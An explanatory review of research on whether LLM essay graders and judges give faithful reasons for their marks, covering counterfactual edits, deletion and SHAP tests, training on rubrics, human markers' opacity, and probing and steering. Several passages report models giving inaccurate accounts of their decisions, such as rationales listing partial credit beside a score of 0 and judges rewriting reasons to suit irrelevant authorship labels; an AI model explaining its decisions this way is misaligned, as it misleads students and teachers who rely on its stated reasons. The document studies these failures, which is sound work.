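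The remaining possible explanation is poor self-prediction. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces from the house-price task. The model compared distances competently, but it reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general and didn't consider what it would say about the revised house. They then gave it a six-step plan that told it to imagine seeing each candidate for the first time and predict its own answer. Validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. They suspect this is because ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in another session. This explanation is less certain than the rest because it is based on one model and one task, but it fits both the overshooting and the undershooting.

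### Larger models and film reviews

Kalyvas and colleagues got a more encouraging result with ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then made a minimal edit meant to change its own answer, and classified the edited text.

Averaged over three prompts, the flip rate on film reviews rose from 4 percent for the smallest Llama model to 89 percent for the largest, and from 12 to 87 percent for Qwen. On the sentence task, it rose from 20 to 89 percent for Llama and from 51 to 94 percent for Qwen. In a regression over all the results, the flip rate rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

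But the gain was very uneven. On film reviews, Llama's flip rate rose from 46 percent at 3 billion parameters to 90 percent at 8 billion, then stayed there at 70 billion. On the sentence task, it rose another 25 points between 8 and 70 billion. For film reviews at least, the regression figure mostly reflects improvement among the smaller models.

One of the three prompts had the model first list the words that caused its answer and then change only those. This prompt produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Its edits also fell most often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, again in 15 of the 20. But these edits were not more faithful. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, the share of edits that fell on human-marked evidence rose from 43 percent with the plain prompt to 60 percent with this one,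 while the flip rate fell from 92 to 82 percent.

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt lowers faithfulness, which slightly overstates the result. The prompt's average flip rate over all 20 combinations was 63 percent, compared with 62 percent for the plain prompt and 65 percent for a prompt that kept the original classification in view while the model wrote the edit. Only the three largest Qwen models did consistently worse with it than with the plain prompt. Still, it makes explanations look much more human without making them more accurate, which is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by reading them.

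### How far the two results conflict

Both teams asked for minimal edits, but the largest models in one study flipped their answers about nine times in ten, while the average in the other was about three in ten. Much of the gap comes from what each team could measure. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived. On film reviews, their two largest models scored between 0.78 and 0.92, where 1 means identical text. Those edits are close to the original, but nobody knows how close the nearest valid edit was. In an example in their prompts, the edit replaces all three criticisms of a film with praise, and changing one or two might have been enough. By the standard of Mayne and colleagues, many of these edits could be larger than necessary, like the ones that followed the plain request.

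The tasks also differ. Any competent model can recognize a glowing review, and most glowing reviews are far from the decision boundary. Whether a 34-year-old with an associate's degree earns more than $50,000 is a close call, so predicting a model's answer requires knowledge of that particular model.

The findings on model size conflict less than they seem to. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, well past the point where Llama's flip rate on film reviews levelled off.

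The main disagreement is about what a flip shows. Kalyvas and colleagues take it as a sign that the model has located the evidence behind its own decision, but a model that only knew what positive reviews look like in general could write edits that work just as well. Testing one model's edits on another would help to distinguish these two explanations. If the edits flipped the other model's answers as often as the first model's own, they would show general knowledge rather than self-knowledge. Neither team tried this with edits. For explanations in prose, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison on 18 newer models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, and found that a model's own explanations helped to predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did.

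Essay grading resembles both the film-review task and the income task. Most graders can write a better essay, because the qualities of good essays are common knowledge, but each grader draws the line between a 3 and a 4 in a different place. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. A student who asks "why not a 4?" is asking about that line, so the question is closer to the income task.

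### Student writing and newer models

Neither study used essays. In the closest test on student writing, McNichols and colleagues also prompted two Claude models to make minimal edits to the schoolchildren's summaries to move them towards a requested score, sometimes lower than the original. A separate model did the marking, so this tested whether the Claude models could reach a requested score on the other model's scale.

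Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a QWK of 0.34 between requested and awarded scores, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.14. Results depended heavily on the criterion. Sonnet reached 0.65 for wording and 0.60 for details, but only 0.14 for the main idea and 0.11 for organisation, barely better than chance. Giving it example summaries at each score raised the last two to 0.58 and 0.50. Sonnet's rewrites were supposed to be minimal, but their average similarity to the originals was only 0.38, so it changed more than 60 percent of the characters and still often missed the requested score.

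Rewriting on that scale also brings in the model's own style, which can raise the mark by itself. In an experiment in *LLM-REVal* (2025), a language model polished research papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. The more of a paper it polished, the higher LLM reviewers scored it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that models rated their own feedback higher than human experts did. It cites evidence that LLM evaluators favour any text that is predictable to them, and a grader's own rewrite should be highly predictable to it.

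*iFlip* (2026) presents a method in which the model revises each edit after getting feedback that includes the classifier's new confidence. This balanced validity against the size of the edit better than three methods that allow only one attempt. But the information about the boundary then comes from repeated regrading, so the procedure is a search with a language model as the editor, and it may settle on the grader's mistakes as other searches do.

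Training may bring models closer to real self-knowledge. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that models became substantially better at predicting how edits to a prompt would change their own answers after they were trained to do so. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model with similar training predicted its own current behaviour better than it predicted the behaviour in its training examples, after the two had diverged. If training can improve self-knowledge, the failures of 2025 may be due more to the usual training than to a permanent limit. A provider would still have to show the same improvement on essays and grades.

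### "With a clearer thesis you would have had a 4"

Suppose an LLM grader gives an essay on school uniforms a 3 and tells the student, "With a clearer thesis you would have had a 4." The essay opens by saying that people disagree about uniforms. Nobody can check the grader's claim because the grader doesn't say what the clearer thesis would be, so the teacher asks it to rewrite the essay with one.

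The grader might change only the opening, to say that schools should abolish uniforms because poorer families can't afford them. If that version gets a 3 in a fresh context, the edit wasn't enough to raise the mark to a 4, and the explanation was false. A student who followed the advice would have improved the essay but received another 3. The failed edit still shows that this clearer thesis would not have been enough on its own. If the teacher had asked for the new mark in the same conversation, the grader might well have given the predicted 4, which would have seemed to confirm the false explanation.

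A grader asked what would have changed its mark might rewrite the whole essay, with a new thesis, better evidence, reordered paragraphs and no spelling mistakes. The new version is then graded and gets a 4, and the student concludes that the thesis was the problem. To test this, the teacher can have two more versions graded, one with the new thesis and the original body, and one with the original thesis and the rewritten body.

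| New thesis, original body | Original thesis, rewritten body | What the 4 depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | The thesis, as the grader said |
| 3 | 4 | The rest of the rewrite |
| 3 | 3 | Both together |
| 4 | 4 | Either one |

In the second row, the student could spend a week on thesis statements without gaining a mark. A rewrite that gets a 5 is also a warning sign, because it overshoots the grade the student asked about.

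A failed explanation would be most convincing if the grader first listed what held the essay back, naming the thesis as teachers often do, and then edited only the sentences a teacher would have underlined. The teacher would probably agree with every change, and might be right that the changes improve the essay. But evidence from film reviews suggests that such an edit is no more likely to change the grade than one that looks less sensible, so the teacher would still have to regrade the edited essay before telling the student that it would have earned a 4.

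## Testing the reasons that graders and human markers give

Graders that explain their marks usually add a remark, such as "No higher mark, because no evidence is cited," rather than rewrite the essay. Teachers can test such a remark by editing the essay themselves and having it graded again. If the lack of evidence kept the school-uniforms essay at a 3, adding some evidence should raise it to a 4.

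A 4 would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the new sentence also makes the essay longer. The teacher therefore needs a second copy with an equally long addition that contains no evidence.

### Supplying the missing fact

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports a test with controls of this kind, on choices between candidate answers rather than on grades. Small open language models were given a question and short profiles of four or six candidates. Each model picked one candidate, then named another it had ruled out and wrote what was missing from that profile. One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B ruled out the 1921 film *The Hole in the Wall* "because the profile does not mention the director's death."

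Rastogi then added a sentence to one profile and had the model choose again, without showing it its earlier answer. Llama responded to the four edits as follows:

| Sentence added | To the rejected film | To a film the model had not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| A director's death in 2010 | Switched to the rejected film | Kept its choice |
| An unrelated fact about Chilean football | Kept its choice | Kept its choice |

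The death in 2010 was a different director's, but this didn't matter for the test. The model's stated objection was that the profile mentioned no death, and the profile now mentioned one.

Comparing the two rows separates the effect of the named fact from the effect of adding any sentence. Comparing the two columns shows whether it matters where the sentence goes. It might, because the candidate that a model rules out by name is often its second choice, which a small disturbance could move into first place.

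The main experiment tested three models on 387 items with four candidates and 563 with six. Each cell below compares two edits. The first number counts the items in which only the first edit led the model to choose the edited candidate, and the second counts those in which only the second edit did. The odds ratio, in brackets, is the first number divided by the second. Asterisks mark results that remain significant after correction for twelve comparisons.

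| Comparison | Four candidates | Six candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Named fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | 25 to 7 (3.57)* | 32 to 15 (2.13) |
| Named fact or irrelevant sentence, at an unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 (2.83) | 22 to 5 (4.40)* |
| Named fact, at the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 34 to 18 (1.89) | 51 to 25 (2.04)* |
| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 (2.11) | 36 to 9 (4.00)* |

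The ratio of 3.57 is the best evidence that the stated reasons mattered, and it holds up when any one of the three models is left out. Its 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.54 to 8.26. Rastogi had designed the experiment mainly to detect the effect at an unmentioned candidate with four options, and that comparison was not significant (p = 0.24 after correction). With six candidates it was significant, but only because of one model, and the comparison at the rejected candidate was not. Neither was significant in a further run with three other models. The named fact had a larger measured effect than the irrelevant sentence every time, so its effect is probably real, but it is small. Even in the best result, the two edits led to different outcomes in only 32 of about 380 items.

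The strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence to one of six candidates' profiles. Among items where the sentence's location made a difference, it was four times as likely to lead the model to choose the edited candidate if the model had previously rejected that candidate than if it hadn't mentioned them. Someone who only added the fact the model named to the rejected candidate's profile would have credited the model's reason with an effect that came partly from making any edit to that profile.

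The two added sentences also differed in how naturally they read. In the third of items where they were most alike in naturalness, the 3.57 fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. The software that read the answers at first counted some replies that ruled out a candidate as choosing it. With that error, six comparisons would have passed instead of four.

No More Marking's AI judges already choose the better of two essays, so a tester could apply Rastogi's design to them almost unchanged. For a grader that scores one essay at a time, the nearest equivalent to the unmentioned candidate is a second essay that also got a 3 and cites no evidence, but that the grader criticised for something else. If adding evidence raises both essays to a 4, the grader rewards evidence in general, and its remark about the first essay didn't identify anything specific to that essay.

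Before adding anything to the profile, the teacher should check that the complaint is true. In a pilot, about 32 percent of the specific complaints were that the profile lacked something it already contained. Models in the same pilot gave a reason for rejecting a candidate in 21 percent of items when nobody asked for one and in 73 percent when asked, while their accuracy stayed at 68 percent. They therefore gave many of the reasons only because they were asked.

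Rastogi avoids claiming that any stated reason caused the original choice. When a model chooses again, it makes a new decision about a slightly different text.

### When a true reason is not enough

Suppose the teacher adds evidence and the essay still gets a 3. The remark may be false, or it may be one of several true reasons. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has too many assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact disqualifies it. A language model's explanation is that the assets exceed the limit, which is true. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it is turned down again because of the home. Similarly, with the toy grader's 350-word limit, "too short" is true, but adding words alone doesn't earn a 4.

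Arunkumar V had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including American rules on food assistance and student aid. The rules were exact, so a program could check whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the decision. When a refusal had several reasons, knowing that an explanation included a true reason was almost no help in predicting whether acting on the explanation could reverse the refusal. In these cases, the leading commercial models cited enough facts to make a reversal possible 92 to 99 percent of the time, and small open models did so 23 to 70 percent of the time. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84 percent.

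Those figures come from a lenient test that counts any change to the cited facts, even one the explanation didn't suggest. When three of the smaller models had to specify what the person should change, following their advice exactly reversed the decision only 17 to 21 percent of the time. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal, instead of a short note, helped all 14 open models that had much room to improve.

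How a reviewer phrases the question also matters. Three language models approved 84 to 89 percent of the explanations when asked whether the stated reasons were correct. When they were asked instead whether acting on an explanation would work, the best of them, GPT-6 Luna, separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly. A teacher reviewing a grader's remarks should likewise ask "would fixing this raise the grade?" rather than "is this true of the essay?" But GPT-6 Luna was given the rules, and nobody has a list of the rules a language model follows when it marks essays, so the teacher still has to regrade.

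As with the thesis, if adding evidence alone doesn't raise the grade, the teacher can look for a combined effect by fixing the essay's other main faults and regrading it with and without the added evidence.

### Deleting the important sentences

Some explanations point to what is in the work rather than what is missing. One can test these by deleting the passages that supposedly mattered and measuring how much the score changes. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Scoring to Explanations* with transcripts of American elementary mathematics lessons. An expert had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in each 15-minute segment from 1 to 7. Eight fine-tuned language models and nine prompted LLMs then scored 1,230 of these segments.

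For the fine-tuned models, the team found the important sentences with SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result fairly among players that comes from game theory. Suppose a segment scores 3.0 without either of two sentences, 3.4 with only the first, 3.2 with only the second and 4.0 with both. The first sentence raises the score by 0.4 when added before the second and by 0.8 when added after it. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.6, and the second sentence gets the other 0.4 of the one-point gain. A real transcript has far too many sentences to try every order, so SHAP estimates the averages.

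Each LLM instead picked its own ten sentences. The team deleted them one at a time, in order of importance, and had the same model rescore the transcript after each deletion. The last row of the table shows the total change in score divided by the standard deviation of the model's own scores, calculated from the paper's published figures.

| | Fine-tuned models, SHAP sentences | LLMs, their own picks |
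|---|---|---|
| Average change per deletion, range across models | 0.005–0.033 | 0.003–0.039 |
| Average change per deletion, mean of all models | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Total change in standard deviations, range across models | 0.24–1.08 | 0.04–0.34 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP's explanations are substantially more faithful. The raw changes don't support this, because they are almost identical in the two groups. The last row supports it better. The fine-tuned models gave nearly every lesson a score close to 4, so even a small change is large relative to the variation in their scores.

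Either way, the comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation method from the effect of the model. The team used SHAP only on the fine-tuned models and sentence picks mainly on the LLMs, so the LLMs may just react less to losing a few sentences. Separating the two effects would require computing SHAP values for an LLM, then testing the deletion of the sentences chosen by each method on the same transcripts.

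The team swapped sentences between the two groups. Deleting the LLMs' picks changed the fine-tuned models' scores much less than deleting the SHAP sentences did, as expected, since the SHAP sentences were chosen by analysing those models and the LLMs' picks were not. But deleting the sentence that SHAP ranked highest for a fine-tuned model often changed an LLM's score sharply, which suggests that the LLMs' own picks missed sentences that affected their scores.

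The instructions may partly explain this. The prompt told each LLM that an expert had given the score, although a model had predicted it, and asked which sentences had most influenced the score. An LLM that followed the prompt literally would look for sentences an expert would notice rather than those that had affected its own scoring.

The chosen sentences fit this explanation. The LLMs picked remarks such as "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side," which a teacher would recognise as feedback, while the SHAP sentences included "1, 2, 3." and "635." On average, the two methods agreed on only one or two sentences in ten. If "635." did affect the model's prediction, as SHAP indicates, that probably reflects a quirk of the model and not anything about teaching. The models had also learned little about feedback. Giving every segment the same middling score would have been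 wrong by 0.96 points on average. The best fine-tuned model did no better, and the LLMs were off by between 1.02 and 1.98 points.

The LLMs' picks were not arbitrary, however. For three models of each kind, the team also deleted random sentences of similar length. For five of the six models, including all three LLMs, this changed the average score less than deleting the chosen sentences did. For the sixth, the fine-tuned DeBERTa V3 large, random deletions changed it slightly more, and in the opposite direction. Rises and falls also cancel out in these averages, although deleting a sentence that shows poor feedback should raise the score.

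Praise can be tested in the same way, by adding a fault that makes it untrue. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well. Only one, simulated data, substantially changed the scores that language models gave. A grader that praised the analysis in such a project would probably have given much the same mark if the analysis had been faulty.

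*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) applies this idea to reviews as well as scores. The researchers damage a paper's reasoning, then check whether the new review has more comments on soundness, fewer positive statements and a lower score. The automatic reviewers did badly on this test.

### Reasons written to fit the mark

Sometimes the explanation contradicts the mark, so no second grading is needed to test it. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models mark 570 students' answers to a computer-vision exam. One version of the prompt told the grader to be harsh and never to give partial credit if the code did not run, although the rubric required partial credit. In two runs that the team checked by hand, the rationale listed partial credit for various steps in 20 and 43 percent of the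 submissions that scored 0.

A student who read only the rationale would have expected some marks. The model may have followed the rubric when it wrote the explanation and the harsh instruction when it gave the mark, but the researchers could not confirm this. The problem affected open models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did not have this problem, although they marked less accurately under the harsh instruction.

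A mismatch that obvious is easier to catch than a model changing its reasons to suit something irrelevant. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied the second problem in five small open models that judged which of two summaries was better. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model and differed only superficially. The team labelled one as the work of an LLM and the other as the work of an older summarising program, then swapped the labels. Since the texts stayed the same, any change in the verdict or the explanation had to come from the labels.

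When the judges first saw false labels and then learned the supposedly true ones, they changed their verdict 76 to 85 percent of the time. Their explanations changed even when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report this drift as 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that figure is hard to accept. Under their formula, the computer's representations of two explanations of the same verdict would have to be nearly opposite, which almost never happens with texts on one topic. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. In another test, where the team padded one summary with redundant text, the drift was a more believable 0.14 to 0.18.

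They also tried a remedy in which the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and may not edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone before giving a verdict. With this procedure, the judges changed their verdict only 5 to 22 percent of the time after the true labels appeared. They also called most of the near-identical pairs a tie, which they almost never did when asked for a direct verdict.

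When the judges were only told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, they changed their verdicts about as often as before, and the padded summaries swayed them more. These results have no confidence intervals and come from models much weaker than the best graders of 2026. Still, schools could easily adopt the same order of work for essays. They could also test whether a mark depends on a particular note by altering that note and checking whether the mark changes.

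Graders can also fit their marks for each rubric criterion to an overall impression of the work, which is called the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* found this effect when a model marked every criterion in one reply. Asking for each mark in a separate request halved the effect.

Many evaluations of rationales would miss all of these problems. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025), for example, measures how similar model and human rationales are in meaning. High similarity suggests that a model's reasons are plausible, but not that they are faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model that produces convincing rationales should be credited with generating rationales, which is useful in itself, but not with explaining decisions.

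### Training graders to follow the rubric

Developers could also try to make the reasons true by training graders to base their marks on the rubric. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *EDIT*, using a small language model, Qwen3 8B, to mark short exam answers. Two of the researchers work for AQA, an English exam board.

In the opening example, a student deserves 4 out of 4. The grader correctly accepts two points but rejects the other two because the student's wording differs from the mark scheme's, and it awards 2. The training method identifies the step where the model's expected mark moved away from the correct one. The model rewrites that step using a checklist of the marking points, and the developers keep the new version if it can lead to the correct mark. They train the model on these corrected examples and on answers it already marked correctly. A second round of training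 rewards accurate marks and penalises reasoning that strays far from the correct mark along the way.

On biology questions that the model had not seen in training, agreement with examiners rose from a QWK of 0.524 to 0.575. But a grader can agree with examiners more often without following the rubric more closely, so Wu and colleagues also tested rubric-following more directly. They edited the mark scheme, left the student's answer unchanged, and checked whether the mark changed as it should. For example, if doubling the marks available should turn a 2 into a 4 but the grader awards a 3, the mark has moved half as far as it should, an error of 0.5.

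| Change to the mark scheme | Average error before training | After the first round | After both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted mark bands | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.083 |
| Rescaled total marks | 0.733 | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| Average over all edits | 0.412 | 0.285 | 0.297 |

The training helped, mostly with rescaled totals, but even the best version was off by half the correct change on those. The second round made marks more accurate but slightly less responsive to the rubric. The figures leave out marks of 0, which don't change under any of the edits.

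This test is needed because editing the student's work can't fully show whether a grader follows its instructions. A grader that has learned from old essays to reward evidence will do so whether or not the rubric asks for it. If someone removes the evidence requirement from the rubric and the grader still withholds a 4 for lack of evidence, then "the rubric requires evidence" was not its real reason.

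Jin and colleagues trained a grader to contrast neighbouring marks explicitly, and rewarded it for feedback that does well on a checklist of 166 yes-or-no items, which another language model fills in. The grader reached a QWK of 0.803 on a standard collection of essays, and people preferred its feedback to that of a version trained on scores alone. This helps students who want useful comments, but the checklist rewards good feedback on the essay, which may not faithfully explain the mark.

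Much simpler training can remove some of the worst faults. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on about 3,900 human-marked answers. Harsh instructions then changed the models' average error by at most 0.32 points, compared with up to 20 points for the original models. The team did not report whether the fine-tuned models' rationales matched their scores any better.

### The reasons that human markers give

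A common defence of automated graders is that human markers are black boxes too. Daisy Christodoulou discussed this idea in her 2020 book *Teachers vs Tech*, and it has considerable merit. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report accurately what influenced their judgements. Rastogi cites an experiment in which people chose between faces and then received the one they had not chosen. At most 26 percent noticed, and the others justified a choice they had never made. A teacher who writes "no evidence" next to a 3 could be similarly mistaken about why they gave that score.

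Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, looked for this in real marking. They describe 400 grading records in which 10 tutors marked 100 stories by secondary school students on ten criteria, such as plot, characters and accuracy, and highlighted passages as evidence for their marks. Talsania and colleagues built a formula to reconstruct each total from these records. Removing a whole criterion changed the reconstructed total considerably, while removing highlighted passages barely changed it. They conclude that the passages may be mostly justifications that tutors added afterwards.

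The formula would give that result whatever the tutors had done. For each criterion, it calculates

*p* = (1/|*S*|) × Σ (marks awarded / maximum marks), summed over every passage in *S*

where *S* is the set of passages that the tutor highlighted for that criterion. But the marks belong to the criterion, not to the passage, so the formula averages the same number over and over. One tutor gave an essay a third of the marks for characters and highlighted four passages. The average of four thirds is a third. Take away three of the passages and it is still a third, and only when the last one goes does the formula set *p* to zero. Removing some of the passages therefore can't change the result, even if a tutor based the mark entirely on them.

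A second test in the paper has a similar flaw. Talsania and colleagues sorted six of the criteria into important and unimportant groups by how much the reconstructed total fell without them. They then showed that removing the important ones lowered the total more, but the sorting had guaranteed that result. The size of the data is also unclear, because the degrees of freedom in their analysis of variance imply 183 gradings of 50 essays.

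Which tutor marked an essay accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in scores, and the number of highlighted passages for each criterion explained only 16 percent. The passages may still have mattered to the scores, since a tutor can highlight a passage because it is bad.

The conclusion may still be right, since it fits what Nisbett and Wilson found. But these records can't show it, because the marks in them never change. Testing it would require altering the stories, for example by removing a passage a tutor had praised, and having people mark the new versions. The same tutor would remember the original, so different tutors would have to mark each version. The results would then show what tutors respond to on average, not whether one tutor's reason for one mark was true.

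So human markers are probably opaque, and in some ways they are harder to test than machines. That is a fair answer to anyone who would ban automated graders until they can fully account for every mark, since no teacher could meet that standard. It can also be fair to prefer the automated mark. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that two people agree on which of two pieces of creative writing is better about 85 percent of the time, and that their AI judges agree with people 82 to 83 percent of the time. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements and finds that most involve a person who pressed the wrong button or was misled by bad handwriting. Christodoulou and Wheadon run the company that sells the system, but the finding is plausible.

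The fallibility of human markers doesn't excuse a provider that presents an untested remark as the reason for a grade. It doesn't make the remark any more accurate, and the provider can check the remark more easily than a school can check a teacher's, because an automated grader can mark a dozen versions of an essay in separate sessions without remembering any of them.

An automated grader's mistakes can also affect more students than a human grader's. In the exam that Habibullah and colleagues studied, the average gap between two human graders' totals ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points out of 35, depending on the pair, so a student's mark was partly luck. But each pair marked only about 57 students, whereas a single automated grader could make the same mistake with all 570.

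Christodoulou accepts that people may be as opaque as machines but still wants human judgement in marking, because "we want our students to learn to write in ways that other humans appreciate." This argument is about the purpose of writing, so it would hold even if an automated grader gave perfect explanations of its decisions.

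## Looking inside the grader

Anyone with a copy of an open language model can record every number it computes while grading an essay, which nobody can do with a teacher's brain. Altered essays and deletion tests show what a grade depends on, but not how the grader computes it. For example, if a teacher corrects an essay's grammar and the grader then raises its separate marks for grammar and vocabulary, the marks alone can't show whether both rose because of one overall impression or because the corrections also improved some word choices.

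### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text in layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer updates a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into probabilities for the next word. If the text is an essay followed by a request for a score, the model is about to write the score at that point, so researchers usually look at the activations at the final position.

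A probe is a simple formula for predicting something, such as an essay's mark, from the model's activations. Researchers record the activations for a set of marked essays and choose a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the human mark. If the formula also predicts the marks of essays they held back, the activations contain information about the quality of the writing.

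Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, fitted probes to six open models, one for each attention head (a component that passes information between words), which meant 1,024 probes for Llama 2 7B. They trained the probes on essays about some topics and tested them on another. The best heads in Qwen3 8B reached an average QWK of 0.65 with human markers, against 0.60 for the best earlier system built for the task. However, they chose the best heads by their results on the test essays, which inflates the probes' scores, and they warn against concluding that the probes beat the earlier system. A safer conclusion is that even models not trained to mark essays contain a good deal of information about essay quality that probes can read.

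A model might not use the information that a probe can read from it. A teacher can recognise a student's handwriting and still mark the essay without regard to who wrote it. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers steer it by changing its activations while it runs and checking whether the score changes. Earlier work on essay graders had not done this. In 2023, for example, Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé looked for the "implicit rubrics" of such graders by matching parts of the graders' activations with groups of features that people can understand.

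### Finding a direction for each criterion

Huang and colleagues used probes and steering on 25 open models from 14 families, with 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters. All were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models scored 75 answers from BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English for college students. BESTEP's rubric has six criteria: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument. Not every criterion applies to every task, and human raters scored the answers holistically, not by criterion.

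The team first fitted a probe to every layer of every model. They left out one answer at a time and predicted its human score with a probe fitted to the others. The table gives R² for the best layer, averaged over the models. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average score.

| | Short answers | Opinion emails | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scored answers | 21 | 24 | 30 |
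| Average length in words | 47 | 117 | 214 |
| Mean peak R² | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Models whose peak beat chance | 9 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Separation of the criteria | −0.22 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

To check for chance, the team shuffled the human scores 1,000 times and refitted the probes, correcting for the number of layers tried. This rules out luck for the essays, but the probes could still be detecting something that correlates with quality, such as length. By the last layer, R² had typically dropped by a third from its peak, and in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task the probes' predictions were worse than guessing the average.

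To find the separate criteria, the team needed pairs of essays that differed in only one of them. They had Llama 3.3 70B damage 26 high-scoring answers on one criterion at a time, producing 104 degraded versions. Two trained BESTEP markers, working separately, named the damaged criterion correctly every time, so the damage was recognisable, though other qualities may have changed too.

For each criterion, the team then calculated

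direction = average activations of the originals − average activations of the degraded versions

and scaled the result to a length of 1. Imagine a model with only two activations. The originals average (9, 6), the versions with damaged grammar (4, 3) and the versions with damaged vocabulary (4, 9). The grammar direction is then (5, 3) and the vocabulary direction (5, −3), before scaling. Both kinds of damage lower the first number, but they move the second in opposite ways. Their cosine similarity is 0.47, where 0 would mean unrelated directions.

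In the real models, the similarity between grammar and vocabulary was 0.49 after a correction for noise. Other pairs ranged from −0.10, for grammar with relevance of the argument, to 1.00, for grammar with spelling and punctuation. The 1.00 comes only from the short answers, and it may partly reflect degraded versions where one kind of error came with traces of the other.

The last row of the table shows how much more similar a criterion's direction is to the same criterion's direction in other tasks than to the directions of different criteria in the same task. A positive value means that criteria tend to have their own directions. They usually did in the emails and essays, but they did not in the short answers.

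### Pushing on one criterion at a time

The steering test started with a degraded essay, for example one with damaged grammar. While the model read the grading prompt, the team added the grammar direction to its activations at one layer, at four different strengths. They calculated the score as the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so 60 percent on a 3 and 40 percent on a 4 gave a score of 3.4. Then they repeated the test with the directions for the other criteria. If the model controlled each criterion separately, they expected the grammar direction to raise this essay's score the most.

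Steering with a criterion's own direction raised the score by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points for five of the six criteria and had no detectable effect for the sixth, relevance of the argument. But the matching direction beat a mismatched one by an average of only 0.0074 points, or 1.74 percent of the effect. Huang and colleagues counted an advantage as meaningful if it was more than 0.05 points or 10 percent. Four criteria both moved the score and had directions the team could measure reliably. These allowed ten comparisons, and the matching direction had no detectable advantage in any of them. On essays with damaged vocabulary, the direction for spelling and punctuation raised the score more than the vocabulary direction did.

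This can happen even when the directions differ. If the two-number model's score depends only on the first number, a step of length 1 in either direction raises that number by 0.86, and the difference in the second number has no effect on the score.

The team also tested the direction their probes had used to predict human scores. It raised the models' scores by 0.13 points on average, less than the criterion directions did at every strength. The models may therefore base their scores more on surface features of the language than on the quality that a probe can detect in their activations.

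### Noise and overlap

Each criterion's direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of answers, so errors in the directions could have hidden a real difference. To measure how reliable the directions were, the team repeatedly split the pairs in half and compared the directions from each half. In the most reliable quarter of cases, the matching direction raised the score by 0.670 points and a mismatched one by 0.605, an advantage of 8.3 percent. The 0.065-point gap exceeds the team's own threshold of 0.05, so "negligible" is too strong a word for the most reliable directions. Still, about nine-tenths of the effect didn't depend on choosing the right criterion.

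Overlap between the directions could also have hidden separate control, so the team removed the part of the directions shared by all the criteria in a task. In the two-number model, this would leave only the second number. The remaining directions lowered the score slightly, by 0.093 points when they matched the damage and 0.100 when they didn't. Random directions had about the same effect.

A gentler version of this check removed only the overlap between two particular criteria. What remained raised the score by 0.194 points more than a random direction did when it matched the damage, and by 0.181 points more when it didn't. The difference between these two effects could easily be zero. The parts that distinguish two criteria can therefore affect the score, but the effect is about the same whether or not they match the damage.

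### Merged criteria, halo or a simple total

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for this result. The models may merge criteria that the rubric keeps apart, or they may reproduce the halo effect in human marks. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, and researchers have since documented it in the marking of writing. Without separate human marks for each criterion, the 75 answers can't show which explanation is right.

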